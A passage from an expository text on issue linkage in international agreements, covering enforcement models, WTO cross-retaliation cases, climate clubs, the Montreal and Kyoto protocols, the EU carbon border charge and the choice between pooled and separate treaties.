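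Lee's explanation is that enforcement depends on someone noticing violations and pressing the government to act, and international organizations can help a group do both. In a comparison of campaigns against illegal logging, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group with many ties to international organizations, supported trade deals more than the Sierra Club did. Political access doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the Sierra Club lobbied on an average of 96 bills a year between 2006 and 2020, more than some groups that frequently supported the packages. But the ties may not be the cause either, because groups that trust international institutions may be more likely both to work with them and to accept trade deals.

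In the forest example, then, the 12 opponents will switch only if they believe that the other country will really protect the forest.

Toenshoff (2024), in *Defensive issue linkage*, argues that many environmental clauses are attempts to save trade agreements from opposition they provoked. As trade agreements expanded into product standards, investment and government purchasing, they began to constrain environmental policy. Environmental groups that had paid little attention to trade started campaigning against the agreements, mostly asking for exemptions or the removal of whole chapters. Negotiators who did not want to shrink the agreements that much also added new environmental commitments. These often failed to satisfy the groups but could satisfy enough legislators and voters. For example, House Democrats agreed to vote for the replacement for the North American Free Trade Agreement only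 after the US government had strengthened its environmental provisions.

Toenshoff found that the pattern of environmental clauses in trade agreements concluded between 1989 and 2016 was consistent with this account. Such a clause can help an agreement pass without making the whole package more popular than a narrower one. If broadening an agreement loses ten votes and an environmental clause wins back eight, the broader agreement still has two fewer votes than the narrower one.

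### When governments propose links

If governments add clauses to rescue agreements in trouble, a simple comparison of agreements with and without them will make linkage look worse than it is. McKibben (2014), in *To Link or Not to Link?*, studied when states tried to change the agenda at the United Nations climate conferences in Bali in 2007 and Copenhagen in 2009. According to the paper's web appendix, McKibben used recordings of the talks to identify proposals to add or remove issues. At Copenhagen, for example, Sierra Leone wanted to add forest law enforcement, and Brazil wanted to postpone discussion of carbon capture. States proposed additions in about 21% of observations and removals in about 11%.

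McKibben used each state's vulnerability to climate change and its income to estimate how much it would lose if negotiations failed, and also estimated how much scope for trades the existing agenda offered. When there was more scope for trades, states with the most to lose were less likely to propose new issues, while states with little to lose showed no clear change. Large emitters, which would bear much of the cost of an agreement, became more likely to propose removing issues. This makes sense if vulnerable states avoid disturbing an agenda that already looks likely to produce a deal, while large emitters try to weaken it.

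So the states that most needed an agreement tended to add issues when the agenda gave them less to trade. If the same is true elsewhere, selection makes linkage look less effective than it is, the opposite of what Downs and colleagues suspected. But the evidence is limited. It comes from two conferences, and McKibben inferred most states' positions from whether the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, classed them as industrialized. A state can also propose a new agenda item without offering to trade a concession on it.

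In *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, McKibben (2008) also studied how the structure of EU negotiations, including whether states care most about different issues in the same bargain, affects their willingness to cooperate. In 2014, McKibben and Shaina Western distinguished links within one agreement from links across several. Researchers can miss links across agreements. For example, a government may give way on fishing this year because it expects help with farm spending next year, and neither agreement will mention the other. Davis left out informal links because they are present in nearly all negotiations and hard to measure. Some talks that these studies treat as unlinked were therefore probably linked, so the studies may underestimate the effect of linkage.

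### Applying the results elsewhere

Poast argues that if linkage works for alliances, where a state's survival may be at stake, it should work in many other kinds of negotiation. But high stakes are only one source of difficulty. The alliance talks had two to five participants, so they are a poor guide to a conference of 160 governments. And if the negative result for 1815 to 1859 is real, linkage offers can help or hurt even within alliance talks, depending on whether the other side values what is offered.

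Davis's result depends on domestic politics in which one organized group opposes part of the deal and another stays out of the argument until its own gains are at stake. A negotiator in another field can look for a group like Japan's exporters and ask whether it believes that neither issue will be settled without the other, and whether it has any influence over ratification. If a leader can approve the deal alone, or the people who would gain are too scattered to lobby, there is little reason to expect an effect as large as the one Davis found.

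These percentages are unlikely to apply to other negotiations. A link can't raise the chance of success by 36 percentage points if it is already 80%. But a government can work out how large an effect would justify a particular concession. Suppose a deal is worth *V* more to the government than no deal, and the talks have a probability *p* of succeeding without a link. The link raises that probability by *d* but requires a concession that reduces the deal's value to the government by *c*. The expected gain is *pV* without the link and (*p* + *d*)(*V* − *c*) with it, so the link is worth offering if *c*/*V* is less than *d*/(*p* + *d*).

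For talks with an even chance of success, a 23-point increase in that chance would justify giving up as much as 32% of the deal's value, and a 5-point increase would justify only 9%. If the offer makes agreement less likely, as Poast found for the earlier period, it isn't worth making even if it gives up none of the deal's value.

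## Enforcing one commitment through another

A year after signing its swap with Southland, Northland could raise its textile tariff again and keep fishing in Southland's waters, and there is no world government to stop it. Northland will keep its word only if it expects Southland to respond to a higher tariff by closing those waters.

Economists call an agreement that rests on such expectations self-enforcing. Enforcement linkage adds to what a cheater can expect to lose, by putting cooperation on other issues at risk too. (Penalties on states that never joined an agreement raise different problems.)

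### When cheating does not pay

Let D be a country's one-time gain from cheating and P its loss in each later period once cooperation has ended. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight its government puts on the next period compared with this one. δ is low if the government is impatient or doubts the relationship will last.

Suppose the other side responds to any breach by ending cooperation for good. The cheater gains D now. It loses P next period, which counts as δP today, then P again a period later, which counts as δ²P, and so on. These losses add up to [δ/(1−δ)]P, so cheating does not pay if

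D ≤ [δ/(1−δ)]P

The multiplier δ/(1−δ) is 9 when δ is 0.9 and 1 when δ is 0.5.

If the figures in the fishing example are yearly amounts, Northland gains 2 a year from the swap (5 − 3). If it restored the tariff, it would get 5 for one year, 3 more than under the deal, and then lose 2 a year. With D = 3 and P = 2, Northland keeps the deal only if δ is at least 0.6. Southland would save 2 by closing its waters and then lose 4 a year, so it keeps the deal if δ is at least one-third. If both governments have a δ of 0.5, both would gain from the deal if it held, but Northland would break it.

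Permanently ending cooperation is a severe response and may not be credible, since both sides would gain by resuming it. Milder responses, such as withdrawing cooperation for a few years, reduce the right-hand side of the condition.

### Two issues under one threat

Now take two issues, A and B, and a δ of 0.5, so that an agreement holds if D is no larger than P.

| | D | P | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
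| Issue A alone | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Issue B alone | 8 | 5 | No |
| A and B linked | 14 | 15 | Yes |
| A and B linked, with B's D raised to 10 | 16 | 15 | No |

When the issues are linked, a breach of either ends cooperation on both. A country that will lose both anyway has no reason to cheat on only one, so linkage combines the two temptations as well as the two losses. In the third row, the total loss exceeds the total temptation by 1, because issue A had 4 to spare and issue B was 3 short.

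In the last row, the link does harm. The country would have cheated only on B if the two agreements were separate, but because they are linked it cheats on both, and the agreement on A collapses even though it would have held on its own. This can happen years after the signing, if an election or a new technology makes cheating on B more attractive.

Chisik and Onder (2017) point out in *Does Limited Punishment Limit the Scope for Cross-Retaliation?* that linking cannot reduce enforcement in most models. In this example, governments could protect A by giving up on enforcing B and agreeing not to retaliate on A when B is breached. The danger comes from a rule that punishes every breach on both issues, whatever the circumstances.

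Linkage also can't make up for slow detection. Suppose D for B is again 8, but nobody notices a breach of B for two periods. The cheater gains 8 twice, which is worth 12 today (8 + 4). The loss of 15 a period starts one period later than before, so it is worth only 7.5 today. The country therefore gains by cheating on B, even though it eventually loses both agreements.

### Why identical issues add nothing

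*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines when competing in several markets at once helps firms collude. Competing in several markets does not always help, because although a firm that undercuts its rivals in one market can face a price war in all of them, it can foresee this and undercut them everywhere at the same time.

Conconi restates the result for governments. If the countries are alike, and the issues are alike and independent of each other, linked enforcement adds nothing. Linking two such issues doubles both the temptation and the punishment, so the condition is unchanged. Two copies of issue B have a combined D of 16 and a combined P of 10, so they fail just as one copy does. Two copies of issue A hold, but each would have held alone.

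Linkage can therefore help only if the issues or the countries differ, or if the issues interact. Issues A and B differ, and one had more enforcement than it needed. In the fishing swap, a more extreme case, Northland gets nothing from its own tariff cut, so no threat confined to tariffs could make it keep the cut. Cesar and de Zeeuw modelled two countries in this position in 1994 and found that they could cooperate only if the issues were linked.

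### Moving enforcement and creating it

Governments can usually use spare enforcement to make the stronger agreement more ambitious instead. Suppose A is a tariff agreement and B a pollution agreement. With deeper tariff cuts, A might have a D of 13 and a P of 13, so that it only just holds, and be worth 13 a year to each country. Adding B to this version fails because the combined D of 21 exceeds the combined P of 18. If the governments go back to the shallower tariff cuts (D = 6, P = 10), they can link A to B, and the two agreements together are worth 15 a year to each country. Each country is better off by 2 a year, but has accepted higher tariffs in return for cleaner air.

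When two policies are independent and one is easier to enforce than the other, linking them strengthens the weaker agreement at the expense of the stronger one. In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, Limão (2002) calls this a reallocation of enforcement and cites a 1992 laboratory experiment by Phillips and Mason in which linking two markets raised cooperation in one and lowered it in the other. Reallocation can fail politically even if it is worthwhile overall. When the link weakens a trade agreement, exporters who lose from the higher tariffs will oppose it, and governments may have no way to compensate them.

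Linkage creates new enforcement, rather than just moving it from one issue to the other, if cheating on both issues is worth less than the sum of the separate gains, or if losing both agreements is worse than the two separate losses combined. The pair that failed by 16 to 15 would hold if cheating on both issues at once were worth 1 less than the sum of the separate gains.

In *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo showed one way this can happen. Suppose a government would gain 6 by cheating on either of two issues, and would lose 5 a period if cooperation on that issue ended. With δ still at 0.5, neither agreement holds alone. But suppose a second gain matters less to the government than the first, and a second loss matters more. Cheating on both issues might then bring a gain of 9 instead of 12, and a loss of 12 a period instead of 10, so the linked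 agreement would hold on both issues.

Linkage can also weaken enforcement. In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo found that this happens when success on one issue makes success on the other more valuable. Governments can then do better by delegating the issues to separate, independent national agencies.

Limão's model concerns policies that affect the same market, such as a tariff on cars and an environmental tax on oil, which both change the cost of driving. A government that breaks a trade agreement and an environmental agreement together raises its tariff and cuts its environmental tax. If a higher tariff makes the environmental tax more useful to that government, it gains less from cutting the tax, so breaking both agreements together brings less than the combined gains from breaking each one alone.

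In the model, this requires pollution that crosses borders, governments that care a good deal about it, and industries competing with imports that are not too powerful. Limão infers that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries that place a low weight on pollution. Those conditions leave out many of the disputes in which people propose trade penalties for environmental ends. (Limão describes the favourable case as one of complements and Spagnolo as one of substitutes, but Limão is comparing policies and Spagnolo payoffs.)

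According to Conconi, Josh Ederington found that linking trade and environmental enforcement brings no benefit when pollution stays inside each country. This result assumes that governments punish a breach by permanently going back to the policies they would choose without any agreement.

Ederington also studied governments that observe each other imperfectly. According to Chisik and Onder, linking agreements can do harm when governments see cheating that has not happened, and can help when they miss real cheating. Suppose each of two separate agreements has a 5% chance a year of ending because of a false alarm. If they are linked so that an alarm on either ends both, the risk to each rises to almost 10%. But if inspectors catch only half of all breaches, they have a 75% chance of catching a country that cheats on both agreements.

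### Better enforcement can delay the deal

The discussion so far has taken the terms of the agreement as given. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to leaving out how states arrive at those terms. A treaty can nearly always take several forms, and states that agree they need one will disagree over which form to choose. If they expect the treaty to last, they have more reason to hold out for good terms.

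Fearon's model has two stages. In the first, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. In the second, they enforce the deal they chose, under a condition much like the one above. When states care more about the future, the deal is easier to enforce. But they also have more reason to hold out for the deal they prefer, because its long-term benefits count for more and another year of waiting matters less.

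Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year in total and the states disagree over whether to split it 60–40 or 40–60. State 1 gets *x* = 0.6 under one deal and *y* = 0.4 under the other, and each state loses *c* = 0.5 a year until they agree. If neither gives way at the start, the expected delay in Fearon's model is

(*x* − *y*) ÷ *r*[1 + 2*c* − (*x* − *y*)]

where *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. With *r* at 10% a year, the delay averages about 1.1 years. With *r* at 2%, it is about 5.6 years.

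Linkage does not make governments more patient, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly. But linkage can cause a similar delay by making more deals enforceable. If only one of the two deals would hold, the state that dislikes it should concede at once in Fearon's model, because it has no other enforceable deal to wait for. A link that makes the other deal enforceable too gives both states a reason to hold out. Real negotiators can often compromise between the two deals, which the basic model rules out, so the delays it predicts are probably too long.

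Some enforcement is still necessary because, as Fearon notes, states have no incentive to negotiate seriously if neither deal would hold. In the model, they also settle faster when the gains from cooperating will last for only a limited time, which is an argument for agreements that expire. But an expiry date also makes cheating more tempting near the end, when a country has little future cooperation left to lose.

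Lopsided terms are also harder to enforce. The state that gains less from a bargain has less to lose if the bargain collapses, unless it would suffer badly without any agreement. A negotiator who wins an extra concession may therefore need more enforcement to protect it.

### Cross-retaliation at the WTO

WTO members accepted agreements on goods, services and intellectual property together, and a country that breaks one of these can lose benefits under another. Trade lawyers call this cross-retaliation. A government cannot simply announce it. Under Article 22 of the WTO's dispute rules, a country that has won a case has to go through several steps:

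1. It waits for the loser to comply within a "reasonable period of time", which should normally be no more than 15 months.
2. If the loser doesn't comply, the two try to agree on compensation. If they fail within 20 days of the deadline, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate.
3. It should first retaliate in the same sector as the violation. All goods count as one sector.
4. If that is not "practicable or effective", it can turn to other sectors under the same agreement.
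5. If that would not work either, and the circumstances are serious enough, it can retaliate under a different agreement.

The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm the violation causes and must stop when the violation does. The losing side can ask an arbitrator to check whether the amount is right and whether the winner followed the required steps.

This punishment is much weaker than the one in the condition for cheating. The law bases its size on the harm to the victim, which can be smaller than the cheater's gain. It also comes late, because the original case can take a year and the loser then gets time to comply.

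Chisik and Onder offer a reason for making cross-retaliation a last resort. In their model, a tariff in the sector where the violation occurred hurts the violator more than an equivalent tariff elsewhere. After a violation, though, both governments prefer retaliation in the other sector because it does less harm to each of them. Countries that expect this milder response commit larger violations, and a rule that steers retaliation into the same sector prevents this. But the basic model assumes equally large countries, so the argument may not apply to a small country whose tariffs would barely affect a large one.

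Ecuador won a WTO case over European restrictions on banana imports. In November 1999 it asked to suspend $450 million worth of obligations, arguing that retaliation in goods alone was not practicable or effective, according to the arbitrators' decision in *EC – Bananas III* (2000). The European Commission reports that on 18 May 2000 the WTO authorized Ecuador to suspend $201.6 million worth of obligations, covering goods, services and intellectual property.

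Ecuador never used its right to retaliate in intellectual property. It reached an understanding with the Europeans on 30 April 2001 that, as WTO arbitrators later noted, ended that right. Froese (2024), in *Negative Reciprocity*, counts the banana dispute among those in which retaliation worked. But the United States had won the same dispute and had permission to retaliate against $191.4 million of European trade. It settled 19 days before Ecuador did. American tariffs on products such as French cheese and Scottish cashmere may have been the main reason the Europeans settled.

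Chisik and Onder found that, by 2017, governments had asked the WTO nine times for permission to cross-retaliate across agreements, and it had authorized this three times, for Ecuador, Brazil and Antigua and Barbuda. None of the three went on to retaliate this way. That alone doesn't show that the threats failed, because a government doesn't need to retaliate if its threat works.

Brazil's threat to retaliate outside trade in goods probably had some effect. In the dispute over American cotton subsidies, Brazil could retaliate this way only if its total entitlement for the year exceeded a threshold, which McGivern (2009) put at $409.7 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program* reports that Brazil calculated a total of $829.3 million for 2010 and planned to apply $268.3 million of it outside goods, mainly to American copyrights and patents.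 That June the United States agreed to pay Brazil every year while keeping the subsidies, and Brazil held off retaliating. The Congressional Research Service (2014) attributes the deal to the threat of retaliation, although Brazil was also threatening ordinary tariffs on $561 million of goods.

Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2013 it received permission to ignore $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights. Froese reports that Antigua sought a negotiated settlement instead, for fear of antagonizing its largest trading partner, and that the United States has offered only about $2 million. A loss of $21 million a year was too small to outweigh the United States' reasons for keeping the restrictions, and a quarrel could have cost Antigua far more than that.

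## Using access and penalties to bring states into an agreement

Cross-retaliation can only be used against a government that has broken a promise, so it can't reach one that never signed the agreement. Such a government may do best by staying out while others bear the burden. Participation linkage is meant to make joining the better choice.

### What a free rider gains

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use an example with five identical countries. Each country starts with 5, which it gives up if it cuts its pollution. Each cut is worth 2 to every country, including the one that makes it, so cutting leaves a country 3 worse off, whatever the others do. If all five cut, each gets 10, but a country that refuses while the other four cut gets 13 (5 + 4 × 2). Each country therefore has a reason to refuse, and they all end up with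 5.

Climate change has a similar structure. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) opens with a simplified model in which a country acting alone taxes carbon only for the damage its emissions do to that country. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy would charge $2.50 a ton. Given the actual sizes of national economies, the average price is about 12% of the efficient price.

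Two countries that cooperate will each count the damage their emissions do to the other, so both will set a higher carbon price than they would alone. But each new member raises the price that all members must charge, which makes leaving more attractive. Nordhaus finds that if countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable. If ten countries formed five pairs, their price would be a fifth of the efficient one. Members could threaten to pollute more whenever a country leaves, but polluting more would hurt them too.

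### The joining test

The remedy is to tie the shared good to something that members can withhold from outsiders, such as tariff-free trade or joint research. A state then joins when

benefits inside − cost of compliance > what it can get outside

What it can get outside includes the other members' restraint, which it enjoys either way, minus any penalty they impose on outsiders. (Proposals to offer access to AI markets in return for safety commitments have to pass the same test.)

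Nordhaus applies the test to the United States, assuming every other high-income country has joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Total without a tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff on outsiders | +36.7 | −15.6 |
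| Total with the tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 |

In Nordhaus's climate club model, the United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club if members impose no tariff on nonmembers, but $44.1 billion better off inside if they do. Much of that advantage comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by charging the tariff on countries that are still outside, and this gain would disappear once everyone had joined. Avoiding the other members' tariffs matters more in the long run. Nordhaus estimates that being the only outsider would cost the United States $10 billion a year even with a 2% tariff, so it would still be slightly better off joining.

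### Nordhaus's climate club

Members of the club agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach with a tax, a permit market or both. They charge a flat tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus tested four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10%, in a model that divides the world into 15 regions.

- With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price.
- At $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3% was enough to bring in all or nearly all of them.
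- At $50, a tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains from cooperation.
- At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

The club fails at high carbon prices because joining costs more while the tariff on non-members stays the same. A country with a tenth of the world economy would have to raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 to join a club with a $25 target, and from $10 to $100 to join one with a $100 target. Each country that stays out also leaves fewer members to impose the tariff. At medium tariffs, a $100 target therefore produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target.

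The regions also differed in how readily they joined under a tariff. Canada joined in 88% of the combinations that had a tariff, but South Africa joined in only 45%. South Africa's economy depends heavily on carbon, so it has to choose between expensive cuts and expensive tariffs. A tariff can leave such a country worse off than before, even if it joins.

Nordhaus also started the model with the original industrialized members of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and no tariff. The coalition collapsed in every run.

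### What happens if outsiders retaliate

These results depend on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg think a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because countries refrain from imposing tariffs only when others do the same.

In their five-country example of retaliation, free trade with each partner is worth 3, but members and outsiders cancel that gain by putting tariffs on each other. A country's payoff therefore depends on how many of the other four join.

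| Other countries that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It joins | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| It stays out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

A country is better off joining only if at least three of the other four join. No country wants to leave once all five have joined, but none wants to join first. If free trade with each partner is worth only 1, a country is better off joining only if all four others do. If it is worth less than 0.75, the country prefers to stay out even if all the others join.

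Barrett and Dannenberg had groups of five students play this game for money. Under one rule, a single player could impose the link on the whole group. When trade was worth 3, 19 of 20 groups tried the link and 15 of them coordinated very well. When trade was worth 1, all 20 tried it, but fewer than half succeeded. Groups that failed rarely recovered.

Under another rule, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, and those players then had to contribute. With trade worth 1, a quarter of the groups never adopted the link, but the rest coordinated successfully. Some of that success came from the rule itself, which left at most one or two players free to refuse. The experiment also guaranteed free trade to groups that did not link. Real governments have no such guarantee, and a failed link could leave them in a trade war.

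### Threats that members would carry out

A treaty with a minimum participation clause binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that with such a clause, a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation on a global public good. Early signers take little risk, and once enough states have joined, the others prefer to join rather than face sanctions. Members never have to restrict trade, because no state stays outside.

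A threat to cut off trade is hard to make credible because outsiders know it would also hurt the countries that carry it out. Barrett's later article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that cooperation is often hardest to sustain where it would bring the largest gains. Countries also gain the most from free riding in these cases, so deterring it takes a heavy penalty, which members may be unwilling to impose.

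A threat becomes believable if members would be better off carrying it out. One reason they might be is leakage, which happens when a polluting industry moves to countries outside the treaty. Suppose a trade ban costs members 4 in lost trade but prevents 6 in damage from production that would otherwise have moved abroad. They would impose the ban even if the outsider never joined the treaty. Leakage gives members this reason to penalize outsiders, even though it makes it harder for a few countries to act alone.

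Nordhaus relies instead on the fact that a large importer can gain from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. But outsiders that are large importers can gain in the same way from tariffs on the club, so the assumption about retaliation matters a lot.

Even a credible threat may not work. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries that differed in fuel demand and exposure to climate damage. In some cases, threatening an embargo stabilized a global agreement that would otherwise have failed. In others, the embargo was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how different the two groups were.

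### Links that lose members

A state that dislikes one part of a linked agreement may stay out entirely, even if that means giving up the other part. Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* studies a pollution agreement tied to one on joint research. In their model, when linking the two attracts more members to the pollution agreement, the linked agreement never has more members than the research agreement would have had alone, and it may have fewer.

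Suppose ten countries are negotiating over pollution and research. If the agreements were separate, all ten would sign the one on research but only three would sign the one on pollution. The others would share in the research but free-ride on pollution. If the agreements were linked, seven countries would sign. Linking them would therefore add four members on pollution but lose three on research.

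| | Separate agreements | Linked, research holds up | Linked, research suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution, net of its own costs | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Research | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 8 |

It will accept the link only if it gains more from the larger pollution agreement than it loses from the smaller research agreement. In this example, it accepts when research is still worth 4 and refuses when research is worth only 2.

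Carraro and Marchiori assume that every country must approve the link, and that each compares its worst outcome under the link with its best outcome without it. This is a demanding standard, which majority voting would relax. A smaller membership can also benefit the countries that remain, since their firms share the new technology with fewer competitors, but it does so at the expense of the excluded countries.

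*Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2002) examines whether a worldwide agreement on both trade and the environment would survive if some countries could propose an alternative. It considers a rule that every agreement must cover both issues. Without the rule, countries can sign trade agreements with some partners and environmental agreements with others.

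The rule can help by blocking some of those proposals, since a group can no longer leave the environmental agreement and keep its trade agreement. According to Conconi, the rule is most likely to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with the gains from trade, and when outsiders can free-ride effectively on an environmental agreement among the rest.

But a compulsory tie between the trade and environmental agreements also restricts how the other countries can respond when one walks out. Without the tie, they might drop the environmental agreement and keep the trade agreement among themselves, and that prospect might keep a reluctant member in. When complying is expensive but a country would gain little from free-riding on a partial agreement, the tie can make it attractive for a single country to stay out of both. The same worldwide agreement might have held without the tie.

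### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, required members to ban imports of ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Non-members that showed they were meeting the treaty's limits could be exempted, so the ban was aimed at free riders. Under a minimum participation clause, the treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

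Barrett considers the trade threat credible mainly because members worried about leakage. The threat also seems to have helped with compliance. When Russia threatened to break its commitments in the 1990s, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. Members could also restrict trade in products made with the chemicals but not containing them, though they never needed to.

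Some statistical evidence suggests that the trade restriction led states to join. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate whether one state's membership speeds up or delays that of others. Barrett and Dannenberg cite this work as showing that, because of the trade restriction, early members caused other states to join. Dates alone cannot easily separate this effect from other ways early members may have encouraged the rest, such as creating a market for substitute chemicals and making them cheaper.

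The ban was also only one of several inducements. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, although both had known about the trade measures since 1987. The threat was apparently not enough without the money, at least for these two. The threat probably did more to persuade small countries that imported the chemicals and could not easily make their own. Cheap substitutes helped everywhere because they lowered the cost of compliance, which the penalty had to outweigh.

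### Russia, Kyoto and the WTO

The Kyoto Protocol had no trade penalty, but it had a minimum participation clause. It could take effect only after industrialized countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States, with 36%, rejected the treaty in 2001, the remaining countries could not reach the threshold without Russia, which had 17%.

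On 21 May 2004 the EU and Russia agreed on terms for Russia's entry to the WTO. President Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway and that Russia would speed up its move towards ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. Russia's parliament approved ratification that October, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

The timing and Putin's statement suggest that the link probably mattered. But by the joining test, Russia seems to have had little reason to stay out. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that when the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia could meet the target without cutting anything, and could hope to sell its unused emission rights. Its main reason to wait was that other governments needed it to join and might offer something in return.

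The EU also had its own reasons to sign the trade deal, in which Russia promised to lower tariffs and raise gas prices for domestic industry. It might have agreed to similar terms without Kyoto. The link therefore probably explains when Russia ratified better than why it ratified at all, and it explains almost none of Russia's emissions. It also did not secure lasting participation. Russia joined the WTO in 2012 and took on no target for Kyoto's second period, which began in 2013.

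### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied in full since January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must pay for the emissions from producing these goods, at a price tied to the EU's carbon market.

The charge starts low because the EU is only gradually withdrawing free permits from its own producers. For most of the goods, an importer buying from a plant that exactly meets the EU's emissions benchmark pays for 2.5% of the emissions from making them in 2026, rising to 100% in 2034. If carbon costs €80 a ton and the benchmark is 1.5 tons of emissions per ton of steel, that importer pays €3 per ton of steel in 2026 and €120 in 2034. Importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027.

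Joining a treaty does not exempt a country from the EU's carbon border charge. The EU deducts any carbon price already paid where the goods were made, and it exempts countries such as Norway and Switzerland that belong to its carbon market or have linked their own to it. A foreign government can therefore introduce a carbon price and collect money that would otherwise go to the EU.

But the charge is much weaker than the tariff in Nordhaus's club, which applies to all of an outsider's exports. Charges based on carbon content miss emissions from goods that a country doesn't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. Nordhaus found that these charges do little to get countries to join a club. Exporters can also send the output of their cleanest plants to Europe and sell the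 rest elsewhere. Russia, now a WTO member, opened a dispute there over the charge in May 2025.

The most plausible effects so far are on countries that expect to pay much more later. Turkey sends roughly 40% of its exports to the EU. Its government cited the border charge as a reason for developing a carbon market, and passed a law for one in 2025. An effect on China is less plausible. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it had been planning to cover heavy industry since before the EU proposed the charge in 2021.

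## One treaty or several: what happens when a state wants to leave

A state can usually leave an agreement it has joined, so governments that want to cooperate on two issues have to decide in advance what a departing member may keep. If one treaty covers both issues, a member that leaves one part leaves all of it, whereas separate treaties let a member leave one and stay in the other.

Covering several issues in one treaty gives a member more to lose by leaving, so a member that is unhappy about one issue may stay. But if it leaves anyway, cooperation also ends on issues where it was going well. Long, Richardson and Stähler (2023) modelled the choice between one treaty and several in *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements*, and found that separate treaties are better when the gains from cooperation are uncertain enough.

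### Why one country's exit hurts the other

In a simple model, two identical countries sign a treaty on one issue before they know how it will turn out. Later, each learns what cooperation is worth to it, which is either a good result *G* > 0 with probability *q* or a bad result *B* < 0 with probability 1 − *q*. The two countries' results are independent. Either country can then leave, in which case both get zero.

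A bad result can be political as well as economic. Vaaßen (2022) points out in *The scope of international agreements* that voters may turn against a policy that benefits the economy, and that politicians can observe the public mood only in their own country.

Suppose *q* is 0.6, *G* is 10 and *B* is −3. A country with a bad result leaves, so the treaty survives only if both results are good, which happens 36% of the time, and so it is worth *Gq*² = 3.6 to each country. If both countries could commit to staying unless both results were bad, it would be worth 5.28 to each. The difference comes from cases in which one country leaves to avoid losing 3 and its partner loses the chance to gain 10.

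The partner would gladly pay 3 to prevent this. But neither country can check the other's result, so a country doing well would also claim to be doing badly to collect the payment.

### Separate and pooled treaties compared

Now add a second issue, identical to the first and independent of it. Two separate treaties are worth 2*Gq*² to each country, or 7.2.

If the treaty is pooled and *G* + *B* is above zero, one good result outweighs one bad result, so a country leaves only if both of its results are bad. The value of the pooled treaty follows in three steps:

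1. The partner stays with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)², which equals *q*(2 − *q*), or 0.84.
2. If the partner stays, a country gets 2*G* with probability *q*² and *G* + *B* with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If both of its results are bad, it leaves and gets zero. Its expected gain is therefore 2*q*[*G* + (1 − *q*)*B*].
3. Multiplying the two gives 2*q*²(2 − *q*)[*G* + (1 − *q*)*B*].

| Bad result (*B*) | Two separate treaties | One pooled treaty |
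|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7.20 | 8.87 |
| −6 | 7.20 | 7.66 |
| −8 | 7.20 | 6.85 |

Separate treaties have the same value in every row because a country leaves before it suffers the bad result. The two designs are equally good when *B* is about −7.14.

In the last row, the pooled treaty is worth less than separate treaties even though it is much more likely to survive (71%, against 36% for each separate treaty), so how long a treaty lasts is a poor guide to its value. Suppose both countries do well on the first issue and badly on the second. With separate treaties, they end the second treaty and each keeps 10 from the first. With a pooled treaty, both stay and each gets only 2.

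When the two issues have different payoffs, pooling is better only if three conditions all hold:

- *G*₁ + *B*₂ > 0
- *G*₂ + *B*₁ > 0
- (*G*₁ + *G*₂) + (2 − *q*)(*B*₁ + *B*₂) > 0

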